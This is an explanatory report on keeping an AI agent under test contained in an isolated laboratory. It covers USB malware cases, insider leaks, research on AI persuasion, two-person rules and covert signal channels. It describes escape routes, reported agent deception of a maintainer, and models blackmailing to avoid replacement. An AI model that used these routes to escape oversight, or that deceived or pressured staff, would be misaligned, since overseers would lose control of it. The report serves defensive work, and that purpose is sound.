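An agent cannot install such a device alone, because people have to make, deliver and fit it, and run the receiver. It might persuade a member of staff to plug something in, but a person would still be doing the installing. The agent could in principle use an implant if it found one already in place. But whoever installed the implant would probably want the weights or the test results, and could collect them without the agent's help. Altered hardware is therefore mainly a danger to the laboratory's secrets, and only secondarily a way for the agent to escape.

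Altering equipment usually requires a person to handle it, but software can change firmware, the code built into devices such as disks and network cards. Kaspersky reported in 2015 that the Equation Group could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from many manufacturers, so that its malware survived reformatting. An agent with full control of a computer might be able to do something similar. This would not give it a transmitter, but the altered disk could carry its code out of the building if the laboratory later sold the machine or moved it to a connected network. Equipment used in such a test should therefore stay isolated or be destroyed.

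### Which defences would have stopped the recorded cases

ESET's advice is meant to keep attackers out of an isolated network, so its measures mostly protect the isolated computer from the drive. A laboratory trying to contain an agent also has to protect the connected computer from the drive. Most of the same measures apply, but some have to be used on the connected computer instead.

**Blocked ports.** In its announcement of the study, ESET (2021) calls removing or disabling the USB ports on every isolated computer "the ultimate protection". If it covered every machine, this would have stopped all 17 frameworks, GoldenJackal's later attacks and the Japanese infection. Most organisations need some way to bring data in, so ESET suggests leaving working ports only on the systems that absolutely need them. Staff can then watch those few computers closely.

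A laboratory can block a port by disabling it in software or by physically removing it. An agent that takes administrator control, as agents did on several of OpenAI's systems, may be able to turn a disabled port back on, but it can't replace one that has been removed.

A scan would probably have caught the Japanese malware, which was of an old type. After that case, Mie Prefecture checked its own drives and found old, inactive malware on 47 of them, as 林 (2026) reports in *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知*. Scanners are good at finding old malware but much less reliable against new tools. USBStealer, for example, went about nine years without a public description. An agent could write a new program, so a clean scan of an outgoing drive is weak evidence that the drive is safe.

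A more dependable measure, which ESET also recommends, is to stop computers from running programs directly from a drive. This would have disrupted many of the frameworks, though not necessarily those that exploited a flaw in Windows itself. To contain an agent, the laboratory would have to apply this rule to the computer that reads the results and keep that computer's software up to date.

**Dedicated media.** A laboratory can also require staff to use only drives that it has bought for the purpose and uses for nothing else. This would have kept out the drive behind agent.btz, whichever account of its origin is right, and the one in Japan. But organisations may not know which drives are in use. Mie Prefecture counted 12,357 drives in use, found that 3,789 were privately owned, and then banned private drives (岡田, 2026, *三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃*).

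Reserving one drive for crossing the gap would not have stopped GoldenJackal, because its malware on the connected computer infected drives as staff plugged them in. A dedicated drive still touches both sides, and a two-way framework relies on such regular trips between them.

**Media that enter but never leave.** Under this rule, staff may bring a drive in but must then keep it inside or destroy it. This would have stopped data theft by every framework that needed the drive to come back out. GoldenJackal would not have received the description of the isolated computer that it used to choose its next tools. But the rule would not have prevented the initial infection in any of these cases, and Stuxnet could still have destroyed the centrifuges.

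This is probably the most valuable media rule for containing an agent, because it lets media in but not out. It works only if it covers everything that can store data, including phones, laptops and replaced disks. In Sanger's account, an engineer's laptop carried Stuxnet out of Natanz, not a USB drive. The rule also leaves the laboratory with no obvious way to get its results, so they need a separate and much narrower route.

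**Fixed peripherals.** A laboratory can attach keyboards, mice and screens permanently, so nobody can swap them or plug a new device into the same socket. None of ESET's 17 frameworks depended on an altered keyboard or mouse, so this measure would not have stopped them by itself. It would make it harder for a visitor to add something like the NSA's USB cards. But if the equipment was altered before it arrived, fixing it in place also keeps the implant in place. The Soviet devices in the typewriters remained useful for years because the embassy trusted the machines and kept using them.

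**Inspection on delivery.** Simple checks would have helped in Japan, where nobody could produce a purchase record for the drives. The army now plans to record where each drive came from and check it for malware at every use. *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (Seo, 2026) reports that the government was also to survey drives at 1,788 local governments, of which only about a tenth strictly enforced their criteria for choosing equipment. From July 2027, local governments may introduce only equipment with a low risk of cyberattack.

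Paper records and approved suppliers protect well against cheap counterfeits, but not against a state that intercepts a genuine product before delivery. Finding the typewriter devices took X-rays and specialists who had reason to suspect something. A laboratory could examine a few keyboards that closely, but racks of AI servers have so many boards, cables and power supplies that inspecting them would be far harder and a clean result less convincing. The laboratory can make tampering harder by buying ordinary stock without announcing where it will go, and by guarding the equipment from the moment of purchase.

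The Japanese army had already banned private drives and made scans compulsory before its systems were infected. Both rules failed during an emergency, when people needed to move data quickly. Removing the ports would have been less convenient but would not have depended on anyone remembering the rules.

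## The people who work inside the boundary

Even a laboratory with no open ports and no outside cables needs staff, and they can carry things out, bring things in or change the rules. An insider is a person with authorised access who leaks something or lets it out, whether on purpose, by mistake or under another's influence. Some insiders steal secrets for their own reasons, some are recruited by an outside power, and some break a rule because it is inconvenient. A capable agent under test might also persuade or deceive somebody into helping it. Courts and inspectors have documented the older kinds of failure in detail. No laboratory has publicly reported an agent persuading or deceiving staff into letting it out of an isolated room, so the evidence on that risk comes from experiments on members of the public.

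### Staff who stole secrets

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. Manning had copied them to rewritable discs over several months. The classified computers could write to discs, and no second person had to approve a transfer. Manning later described lip-syncing to Lady Gaga while copying the files in a workplace shared with other analysts. The Army found out because Manning confided online in a former hacker, who told the authorities.

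Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii, began copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012. The House Intelligence Committee later put the total at 1.5 million, which Snowden's supporters dispute. The NSA learned what he had taken only after newspapers began publishing the material in June 2013. Administrators had been able to copy files to removable media without a colleague's approval. Within weeks of the first stories, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for such work. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency still did not consistently lock its server racks.

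Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. For more than a year before his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified material in online chat rooms. The material included more than 40 images, according to The Washington Times (2023). There was no safeguard limiting what maintenance staff could read. According to the Air Force inspector general's report, quoted in Defense One (2023), IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content". A rule did require everyone to have a valid reason for reading classified material, but many people in the unit ignored it.

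Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the clearest proven theft of AI secrets from a company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account. The pages described the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The charges did not concern model weights. According to the department's summary of the indictment, the uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, about 19 months after the first upload, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

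Google monitored its staff more closely than the military units monitored theirs. The indictment, published by the US Department of Justice, describes logs of file transfers and a database that compared where employees logged in with where their badges opened doors. But on three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the US office. The colleague said Ding had asked for this, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google logged transfers, but it evidently had no barrier that stopped someone from uploading these files to a personal account.

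The jury also convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which would make this a case of spying for a state, but the judge overturned those convictions in August 2026. The judge found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand, though Ding is appealing. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison.

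In each of these cases, the full extent of the theft emerged only after information came from outside, through an informant, newspaper articles, documents circulating online or a conference in Beijing. Undiscovered thefts are missing from the record, so the typical delay may be longer than in these cases.

### Staff recruited by an outside power

The sabotage at Natanz may have depended on a recruit. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence had collected information inside the plant and helped get Stuxnet in. In 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, who died in 2009. Both accounts rely on unnamed intelligence sources. If either is right, the operation used someone with an ordinary reason to be on the site. Iran did not discover Stuxnet until 2010. The plant seems to have lacked a check on what technical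 staff and contractors connected to its equipment.

In a better-documented case, Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance, accepted paid assignments on a freelance work website from someone posing as a client of a consulting business. From 2022 until being arrested in March 2024, Schultz sold the contact, who was in China, at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000. Schultz pleaded guilty and received a seven-year sentence. An employer could require staff to report foreign contacts and outside work, but such a rule is weak if nobody else knows about the contact or the work.

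Anyone who recruited an insider would also give a confined agent the outside receiver it lacks, even if the recruiter wanted only the model's weights.

### Staff who broke rules without meaning to leak anything

Nghia Pho, a software developer at the NSA, took top-secret material home from 2010 to 2015. He told the court he did it to work in the evenings and earn a better performance review. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers then obtained the files from his home computer. The NSA had rules against removing the material but no check that reliably caught it on the way out. Pho was sentenced to five and a half years in prison.

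The people around a thief may also be careless. A colleague scanned Ding's badge as a favour, which defeated one of Google's checks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, some members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four instances of questionable activity, and a smaller number knew more, but they did not report this above squadron level. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel. None of them had wanted to leak secrets, just as the Japanese soldiers who used infected drives during an earthquake response had not wanted to spread malware.

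This kind of failure is probably the most common of the three, and an agent could benefit from it without causing it. For example, a tester who is behind schedule might open the boundary by allowing one exception for a laptop.

### How persuasive AI is in a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent might influence staff deliberately. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

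The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Some returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place.

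| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured a real action, though one that cost participants little. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

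Much of the AI's persuasive advantage came from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. A laboratory could therefore limit how much of an agent's prose any one person reads. The agent would still be a risk, since the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

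Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people had not been told about. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of those finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

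The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a specific payment, the effects were about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the people with that version never encountered the argument, even after Velez and colleagues added features to prompt economic conversations. But the estimated effect on those who did encounter it was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark apparently influences people much less than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them.

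Chatting with an agent is closer to the open condition, while reading its transcript is closer to the covert one, because the text is mostly about the task and the agent cannot draw the reader into an argument. The comparison is loose, but it supports a rule that nobody who can alter the boundary should talk with the agent.

Neither experiment tested trained staff whom an AI asked to break a security rule. Unlike participants changing an opinion on a survey, staff who broke containment could lose their jobs, and colleagues would be around to object. Laboratory staff would also know that the text came from an agent under test. These differences should make the real task harder for the agent. But both experiments measured average shifts in opinion, and an agent needs only one person to act once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of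 those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, so large individual changes did occur. Their follow-up found that most of the effect had faded after five to ten months, but a person who had already opened a connection could not undo the consequences by changing their mind later.

Research on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to click a link or give up a password, is closer to a test of workplace rules. Over eight months, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff than among untrained staff. Training alone, at least the ordinary kind that busy employees receive, is therefore a weak defence against deception.

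Deception may also work better for an agent than argument. Staff routinely act on error messages and requests for missing files, so a false report doesn't have to change anyone's mind about security. In AISI's July tests, agents tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. An agent might also threaten staff. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models facing replacement at a fictional company often threatened to reveal an executive's affair, which they had read about in the company's email. A laboratory can remove the material for such threats by keeping staff email and personal records out of the test environment.

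### The AI-box games

People worried about this long before AI systems could hold a conversation. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, played an AI confined to a computer, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper only had to keep refusing until time ran out to win, and Yudkowsky could not offer any real payment for being released. The first two gatekeepers both let the AI out, though they had said they never would. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

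The games are weak evidence, though they made a strong impression on the people who later founded the field of AI safety. Only five were played, the gatekeepers were volunteers who had been following the debate, and a wrong decision released nothing. Yudkowsky also kept the transcripts secret, so nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on a guard with a real machine to protect. A gatekeeper might, for example, have given in to draw attention to the risk with a surprising result. The games did show that a few people were wrong about how firmly they would refuse. Larger experiments with published methods have since replaced them as evidence about persuasion.

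### What vetting can screen out

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed public proposal for staff at AI laboratories. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024, and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5.

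The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, abbreviated SenL, according to what the person can reach:

- **SenL-1** covers ordinary corporate access. Staff sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, as they do at SenL-2.
- **SenL-3** adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs.
- **SenL-4** adds notice of travel, and verified interviews with the person and with referees.
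- **SenL-5** is for custodians of the model weights. They follow special procedures, work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions after they leave.

Staff at every level fill in a background disclosure modelled on the form for US government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Some of these duties fit the known cases well. Ding hid affiliations with two Chinese companies and a trip to China, all of which a SenL-4 employee would have to disclose. But Ding might have lied on the form, and a private company has few ways to check. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, and they doubt that it is enough. They list government involvement as an open question. They also leave open how to screen people who are not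 US citizens and how far a company may monitor its staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 moved toward government involvement. According to Just Security, it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help that agencies may offer AI companies.

Government vetting also fails sometimes. Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Schultz all held clearances. Very few of the millions of Americans with clearances leak, but nobody knows how much of that is due to the screening. Vetting checks for debts, foreign ties and dishonesty, so it is best suited to preventing theft and recruitment. It does much less to stop a tired employee from skipping a scan, and nobody has shown that it identifies people who would resist a persuasive AI agent.

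### Why some rules require two people

Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with the protected system. Under the SL5 draft, only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort who logs what they do. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action, such as copying weights, before it can go ahead. If the action involves weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft recommends enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

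Snowden and Teixeira were both able to work unobserved, and two-person integrity would have made their thefts much harder. It might have helped less with Manning, because other people were around and did not look at the discs. The US government's definition addresses this by requiring both people to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a guard who cannot read a command line would not qualify. Two-person integrity in a locked room would not have stopped Ding, who uploaded files over a company network, but dual authorisation for bulk transfers might have.

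An agent able to persuade one person may be able to persuade two, so the protection from requiring two people depends on how independently they decide. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to persuade a member of staff has a 2% chance of success. An agent that needed only one person would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If it needed two people who decided independently, its chance would fall to 0.04% per attempt and about 2% over 50 attempts. But if the second person agreed half the time once the first had agreed, the chance over 50 attempts would rise to about 39%, and most of the protection would be lost.

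The objection therefore holds for two people who sit together, read the same transcript and trust each other. The badge scans at Google show how readily a colleague may agree to a small request. Choosing a different type of person as the second approver won't help much, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. To be independent, the two approvers have to see different information and answer to different people.

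A laboratory can put the second approver in a different team and show them only the requested action and the written rule, never the agent's text. The first person then has to propose the breach openly to somebody whom the agent has not influenced and who has a duty to report it. NIST's guidance, which the draft adopts, also suggests rotating the people who approve actions, to reduce collusion. However, an honest colleague may pass on false evidence that the agent has planted, so the second approver needs a way to check the facts independently. A delay between request and approval gives time for that check.

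Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect many defences against states to help against such models too, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to them.

### Who reads the agent's text, and what leaves by the door

An agent can persuade only people who read what it writes. Separating access to the system from access to its contents, which Teixeira's unit did not do, suits a test laboratory well. Staff who maintain machines, hold keys or carry media do not need to read the agent's output, and researchers who read transcripts do not need the power to change the network, connect a device or approve a transfer. A researcher whom the agent persuades must still persuade someone else to take any of these actions.

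The separation has a drawback, because the researchers who understand a test best are often the ones who can tell why it has stalled. They can ask an operator to fix a problem, but the request should be in their own words and refer to an action on an agreed list. A laboratory can reduce the exposure further by reporting results as scores in a fixed format, although somebody must still read the full text when an agent does something unexpected. The people who read it could work in pairs and in short shifts, with a limit on how much they read. That limit is a reasonable inference from the experiment on message length, but nobody has tested it on laboratory staff.

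Searches at the door can catch people carrying something out, whether deliberately or by accident. They would have had a fair chance of finding Manning's discs and the papers Pho took home. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Californian company, moved more than 3,600 files about missile-detection technology to personal storage devices, according to the US Department of Justice and court filings. Searches work best when they apply to everybody, including managers, and when phones and other electronics stay outside so that guards don't have to judge which ones are harmless. The SL5 draft also calls for entrances with two interlocking doors and more than one proof of identity, which would make it much harder for one employee to use another's badge.

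Teixeira first typed out classified text at work, then began taking printed documents home to photograph because he worried that colleagues would notice the typing. A search at the door would have found the paper, but not a memorised password or short message. Searches therefore protect a large set of model weights far better than they protect a few words.

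## What laboratory work shows about signals leaking from isolated computers

Even if an agent behind an air gap has no drive to write to and nobody willing to help it, the machine it runs on gives off signals. Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers using radio waves, magnetic fields, power-line currents, sound, light and heat. They worked under laboratory conditions that a confined agent would mostly not have.

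### Equipment that leaks what it processes

The oldest form of the problem involves no malicious software. During the Second World War, the US military encrypted teleprinter messages with a machine from Bell Telephone. According to an NSA history declassified in 2007, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine worked. The spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered, so Bell's engineers recorded signals for about an hour from a building about 80 feet from one of its message centres in New York, and recovered roughly three quarters of the text. Bell modified the machine to suppress the signals, but the Signal Corps found the new version too cumbersome and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their message centres. The CIA rediscovered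 the problem in 1951, and the government's work on it later became known as TEMPEST.

That work stayed secret for decades. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck published the first open paper on the subject. He reproduced the picture on a computer screen from tens of metres away, using a television and about $15 of extra equipment. Until then, many people had assumed that only specialists with elaborate equipment could do this.

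A passive leak of this kind gives the eavesdropper only what the equipment is handling, such as the text on a screen, but that can include valuable secrets. In 2015 the computer scientist Eran Tromer and colleagues extracted encryption keys from laptops by picking up their radio emissions from about half a metre away. In a test laboratory, a spy with the right equipment might read transcripts from a researcher's screen without any help from the agent.

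### Software that makes a computer signal on purpose

In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson, then both at Cambridge, showed that a program could control the radio signal broadcast by a computer's display equipment. The NSA has a separate name, TEAPOT, for the study of deliberately provoked emanations. An eavesdropper on a passive leak receives only what the equipment happens to emit, whereas a program can pick out a file that never appears on any screen and send it repeatedly until it gets through. Somebody first has to get the program onto the machine.

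*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) divides an attack on an isolated network into getting in, collecting data and getting the data out. Guri, whose group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel produced many of the results below, considers getting the data out harder than getting in. An agent under test starts at the last step.

Radio has produced the highest data rates. Changing currents in a computer's memory, cables and power supply give off radio waves, which pass through most walls. The waves weaken with distance, other radio noise interferes with them, and a metal enclosure blocks most of their strength. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos sent 300,000 bits per second (bit/s) to an antenna close to the computer, with just under 1% of the bits wrong. With the computer half a metre from a concrete wall 15 cm thick, they received 100,000 bit/s in the next room, with an error rate below 0.5%.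 The signal from computers in ordinary metal cases became unusable at around 3 metres, but it carried more than 8 metres when glass replaced the metal plate on the case.

Slower radio channels have worked over several metres. *RAMBO* (2024) reports 1,000 bit/s at 3 metres with 2–4% errors, and 100 bit/s at 7 metres with no errors. *COVID-bit* (2022) also reports 1,000 bit/s, but the signal depended heavily on the machine. Two of the three desktops produced a measurable signal 2 metres away, while the third's signal had almost faded out by 60 cm. In *AIR-FI* (2020), Guri used a computer with no Wi-Fi hardware to produce signals that a nearby Wi-Fi device could detect. A dedicated radio receiver picked up 100 bit/s, but an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter managed only 1 to 16 bit/s.

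Magnetic channels are slower and have a much shorter range, but ordinary metal shielding does little to stop them. A computer draws more current when it works harder, which strengthens the magnetic field around its wires. In *ODINI* (2018), Guri, Zadov and colleagues found that the field from one desktop was about forty times weaker at 1 metre than at 20 cm. They sent 40 bit/s over 5 cm and 1 bit/s over a metre. They also detected a signal a metre from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but detecting a steady signal is easier than receiving a message. *MAGNETO* (2018) used a phone's magnetic sensor as the receiver, which worked without errors at 5 bit/s only when the phone was within about 3 cm of the computer.

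MagWhisper is the most relevant magnetic result for AI laboratories because it uses GPUs. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (2026), Xiao, Feng and Han tested it on three consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer and reached about 133 bit/s, normally with the sensor 10 cm away. When they put the computer in a Faraday cage and the sensor in a nearby drawer, 0.9% of the bits were wrong at 72 bit/s. Error correction lowered the rate to 41 bit/s but let them recover a short personal record and a private key without mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the caged test in *ODINI*, because whole messages got through. The same program also produced a radio signal that a directional antenna could read 14 metres away, but only when the computer was unshielded.

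The changes in current also travel along the building's wiring. To read them, somebody has to attach a sensor to that wiring, and other equipment on the circuit adds noise. A channel called PowerHammer reached 1,000 bit/s with the sensor on the line that fed the computer, but only 10 bit/s with the sensor at the building's main electrical panel.

In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used the power connection between a computer and its USB devices to send data. They sent 0.2 to 0.25 bit/s to a phone charging from the computer, and 1 bit/s by visibly changing the state of a USB mouse. They also picked up a radio signal, but with the antenna touching the USB cable. Their program needed administrator rights, and a user could notice the phone repeatedly starting and stopping charging.

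To send data by sound, a computer needs a part that vibrates, such as a speaker, fan or disk drive. Walls muffle the sound, and background noise can drown it out. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent 20 bit/s between laptops up to 19.7 metres apart, at a pitch too high for most adults to hear. Removing the speakers and microphones prevents this. Another method, Fansmitter, used cooling-fan noise instead, but it reached only 0.25 bit/s, and people nearby might notice the fans sounded odd.

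Light can carry more data, but the receiver must be able to see it. Software can blink an indicator light or make small changes to the picture on a screen. A hard drive's light sent data at 4,000 bit/s, which Zhan and colleagues list as the fastest channel of any kind before their own. A wall without windows blocks this route, as does tape over the light.

Heat is the slowest medium, because a computer takes time to warm up and cool down. In a channel called BitWhisper, one computer varied its temperature and another beside it detected the changes with its built-in sensors. The channel carried between one and eight bits an hour over distances up to 40 cm and, unlike most of the others, worked in both directions.

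The table lists the main published results. Where a row has two rates and two distances, they match in order.

| Channel | Medium | Rate (bit/s) | Distance | Test hardware | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber, Zhan and colleagues | Radio | 300,000; 100,000 | Antenna close by; next room | Two desktops | None beyond the metal case |
| AIR-FI, Guri | Radio | 100 | About 2 m; 8 m from one machine with altered memory speed | Four desktops | None |
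| *COVID-bit* | Radio | 1,000 | Signal measurable to 2 m | Desktops; slower on a laptop and a small board | None |
| *RAMBO* | Radio | 1,000; 100 | 3 m; 7 m | Three desktops | None; copper foil blocked it |
| MagWhisper, Xiao and colleagues | Radio | 133 | 14 m | Desktop with a consumer GPU | None |
| MagWhisper, Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic | 133; 72 | 10 cm; 35 cm | Desktop with consumer GPUs | None |
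| MagWhisper, Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic | 72 | Nearby drawer | Desktop with a consumer GPU | Faraday cage |
| ODINI, Guri and colleagues | Magnetic | 40; 1 | 5 cm; 1 m | Desktops and one server | None for these rates |
| *MAGNETO* | Magnetic | 5; 0.2 | 3 cm; 12.5 cm | One desktop and a phone | None for these rates |
| PowerHammer | Power line | 1,000; 10 | Computer's own line; main panel | Ordinary computers | None |
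| SPECTER, Choi and colleagues | USB power | 0.2–1 | Attached phone; mouse in view | Ordinary computers | None |
| Hanspach and Goetz | Sound | 20 | 19.7 m | Laptops | None |
| Hard-drive light | Light | 4,000 | Line of sight | Ordinary computer | None |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 1–8 per hour | Up to 40 cm | Two adjacent desktops | None |

### How far the numbers carry over to a laboratory

The highest data rate and the longest distance that a paper reports usually come from different tests. BitJabber reached 300,000 bit/s with the antenna at the best spot beside the computer, rather than in the next room. At 12.5 cm, MAGNETO sent only one bit every five seconds, and even then a tenth of the bits were wrong.

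The same channel can also perform very differently when another team tests it. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt GSMem, an earlier radio channel from Guri's group, to compare it with their own. At 1,000 bit/s they measured an error rate of 4.7%, while the original paper reported 0.087%. They suspect their cheaper receiver and the radio noise in their office explain the difference. Through the concrete wall, GSMem's error rate was 38% on one computer, not much better than guessing, but only 5.5% on another. A published rate is therefore evidence of what one team achieved with particular machines, and a laboratory can't infer its own risk from it.

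Nearly all the machines tested were ordinary desktops. Tromer has urged caution about results from consumer hardware, which manufacturers do not design to contain these signals. Equipment built for secret government work may leak far less. However, most AI servers are also commercial products, so an AI laboratory cannot assume that its own machines leak less than the desktops did.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of these channels on a rack of AI servers. The closest results are for the 12-core server in *ODINI* and the consumer graphics cards in MagWhisper. The server's magnetic field was detectable at 1.5 metres, compared with about 1 metre for the desktops and 50 cm for the laptop. Machines that draw more power may therefore be easier to detect, and AI chips draw a lot of power. But a rack also holds many machines whose loads change constantly, and each would add noise to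 its neighbours' signals. In *MAGNETO*, a single heavy calculation on the same computer considerably weakened the signal relative to the background. It's hard to say which effect would be larger in a rack.

### What a confined agent would need

Sending is the easy part, because BitJabber, MagWhisper and most of Guri's channels needed only an ordinary program with no special rights. *RAMBO*, *AIR-FI*, *ODINI* and *MAGNETO* all report that the channel worked from inside a virtual machine, with little or no loss of signal. A virtual machine controls which files and networks a program can reach, but the program still runs on a real processor and memory, whose activity produces the emanations.

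Sending signals may be harder in practice than in these tests, for two reasons. In the magnetic tests, the virtual machine could use all of the computer's processors, whereas a laboratory might give an agent a small share of a busy server. The MagWhisper program needs a GPU, which METR's hardened environments do not provide to the programs inside them.

The receiver is a much bigger obstacle. In every experiment, the same team prepared both ends, so the receiver was in place, switched on and set up for that signal. A confined agent has nobody outside to prepare a receiver for it. It also gets no acknowledgement over a one-way channel, so it couldn't tell whether anybody had received the message or whether to try something else.

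An ordinary phone has a microphone and a magnetic sensor, but it does nothing with a hidden signal unless software on it looks for one. The attack in *MAGNETO* begins by infecting an employee's phone as well as the isolated computer. Guri's attack in *AIR-FI* requires control of the low-level software in a nearby Wi-Fi device, because the device would otherwise treat the signal as interference. An agent behind an air gap cannot infect a phone it has no connection to, so somebody outside would have to do it.

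The person receiving the signal would probably be a thief who wanted the model's weights or other secrets. Only a receiver that knows what to look for can make sense of a hidden signal, so the agent and the thief would need a shared method. That makes them less likely to work together by accident than when a drive carries files to an infected results computer and the thief collects them there.

Signals from an isolated computer are easier to receive if connected machines share the room. BitWhisper used temperature sensors that many computers already have, so an internet-connected computer centimetres from an isolated server could act as a receiver, though an extremely slow one. If agents run on both machines, neither end needs a human accomplice. Nobody has reported agents using leaked signals this way, but the note-sharing at OpenAI is a good reason to keep connected machines away from isolated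 ones.

Small personal devices are another weak point. *SmartAttack* (2025) examines smartwatches as receivers. Staff who hand in their phones at the door may forget that a watch can also have sensors and a wireless connection. A rule that names only phones would not cover watches, wireless earphones or the laptops that visiting engineers bring.

Signals can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) demonstrates that some small embedded devices with no radio hardware can pick up radio commands once an attacker's code is running on them. This would let an outside operator direct malware without waiting for a USB drive. An AI agent has less need for such direction because it can plan for itself, but if it could only send signals out, an inward channel could let it receive replies. The finding concerns embedded devices, so it doesn't show that an AI server could receive commands this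 way.

### Whether these channels deserve the attention

BitJabber was 75 times as fast as the previous record and worked through concrete. These results weaken two objections that Zhan and colleagues say people often raise to covert channels of this kind, that they are slow and that most need a clear path to the receiver. MagWhisper weakens a third, that a Faraday cage would stop the signal. Together, the results suggest that a laboratory shouldn't base its safety on the best published rate, because a new technique can exceed it by a wide margin.

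The secrets worth sending may also be short enough for even some of the slow channels to carry. *RAMBO* counts a password as 128 bits. Software is unlikely to catch the attempt reliably, since the signs are bursts of processor or memory activity that ordinary programs also produce. Guri and colleagues expect many false alarms from such monitoring, and *RAMBO* reports the same problem from its own experiment. Unusual activity would be especially hard to spot on an AI server, which uses its processors and memory heavily all day.

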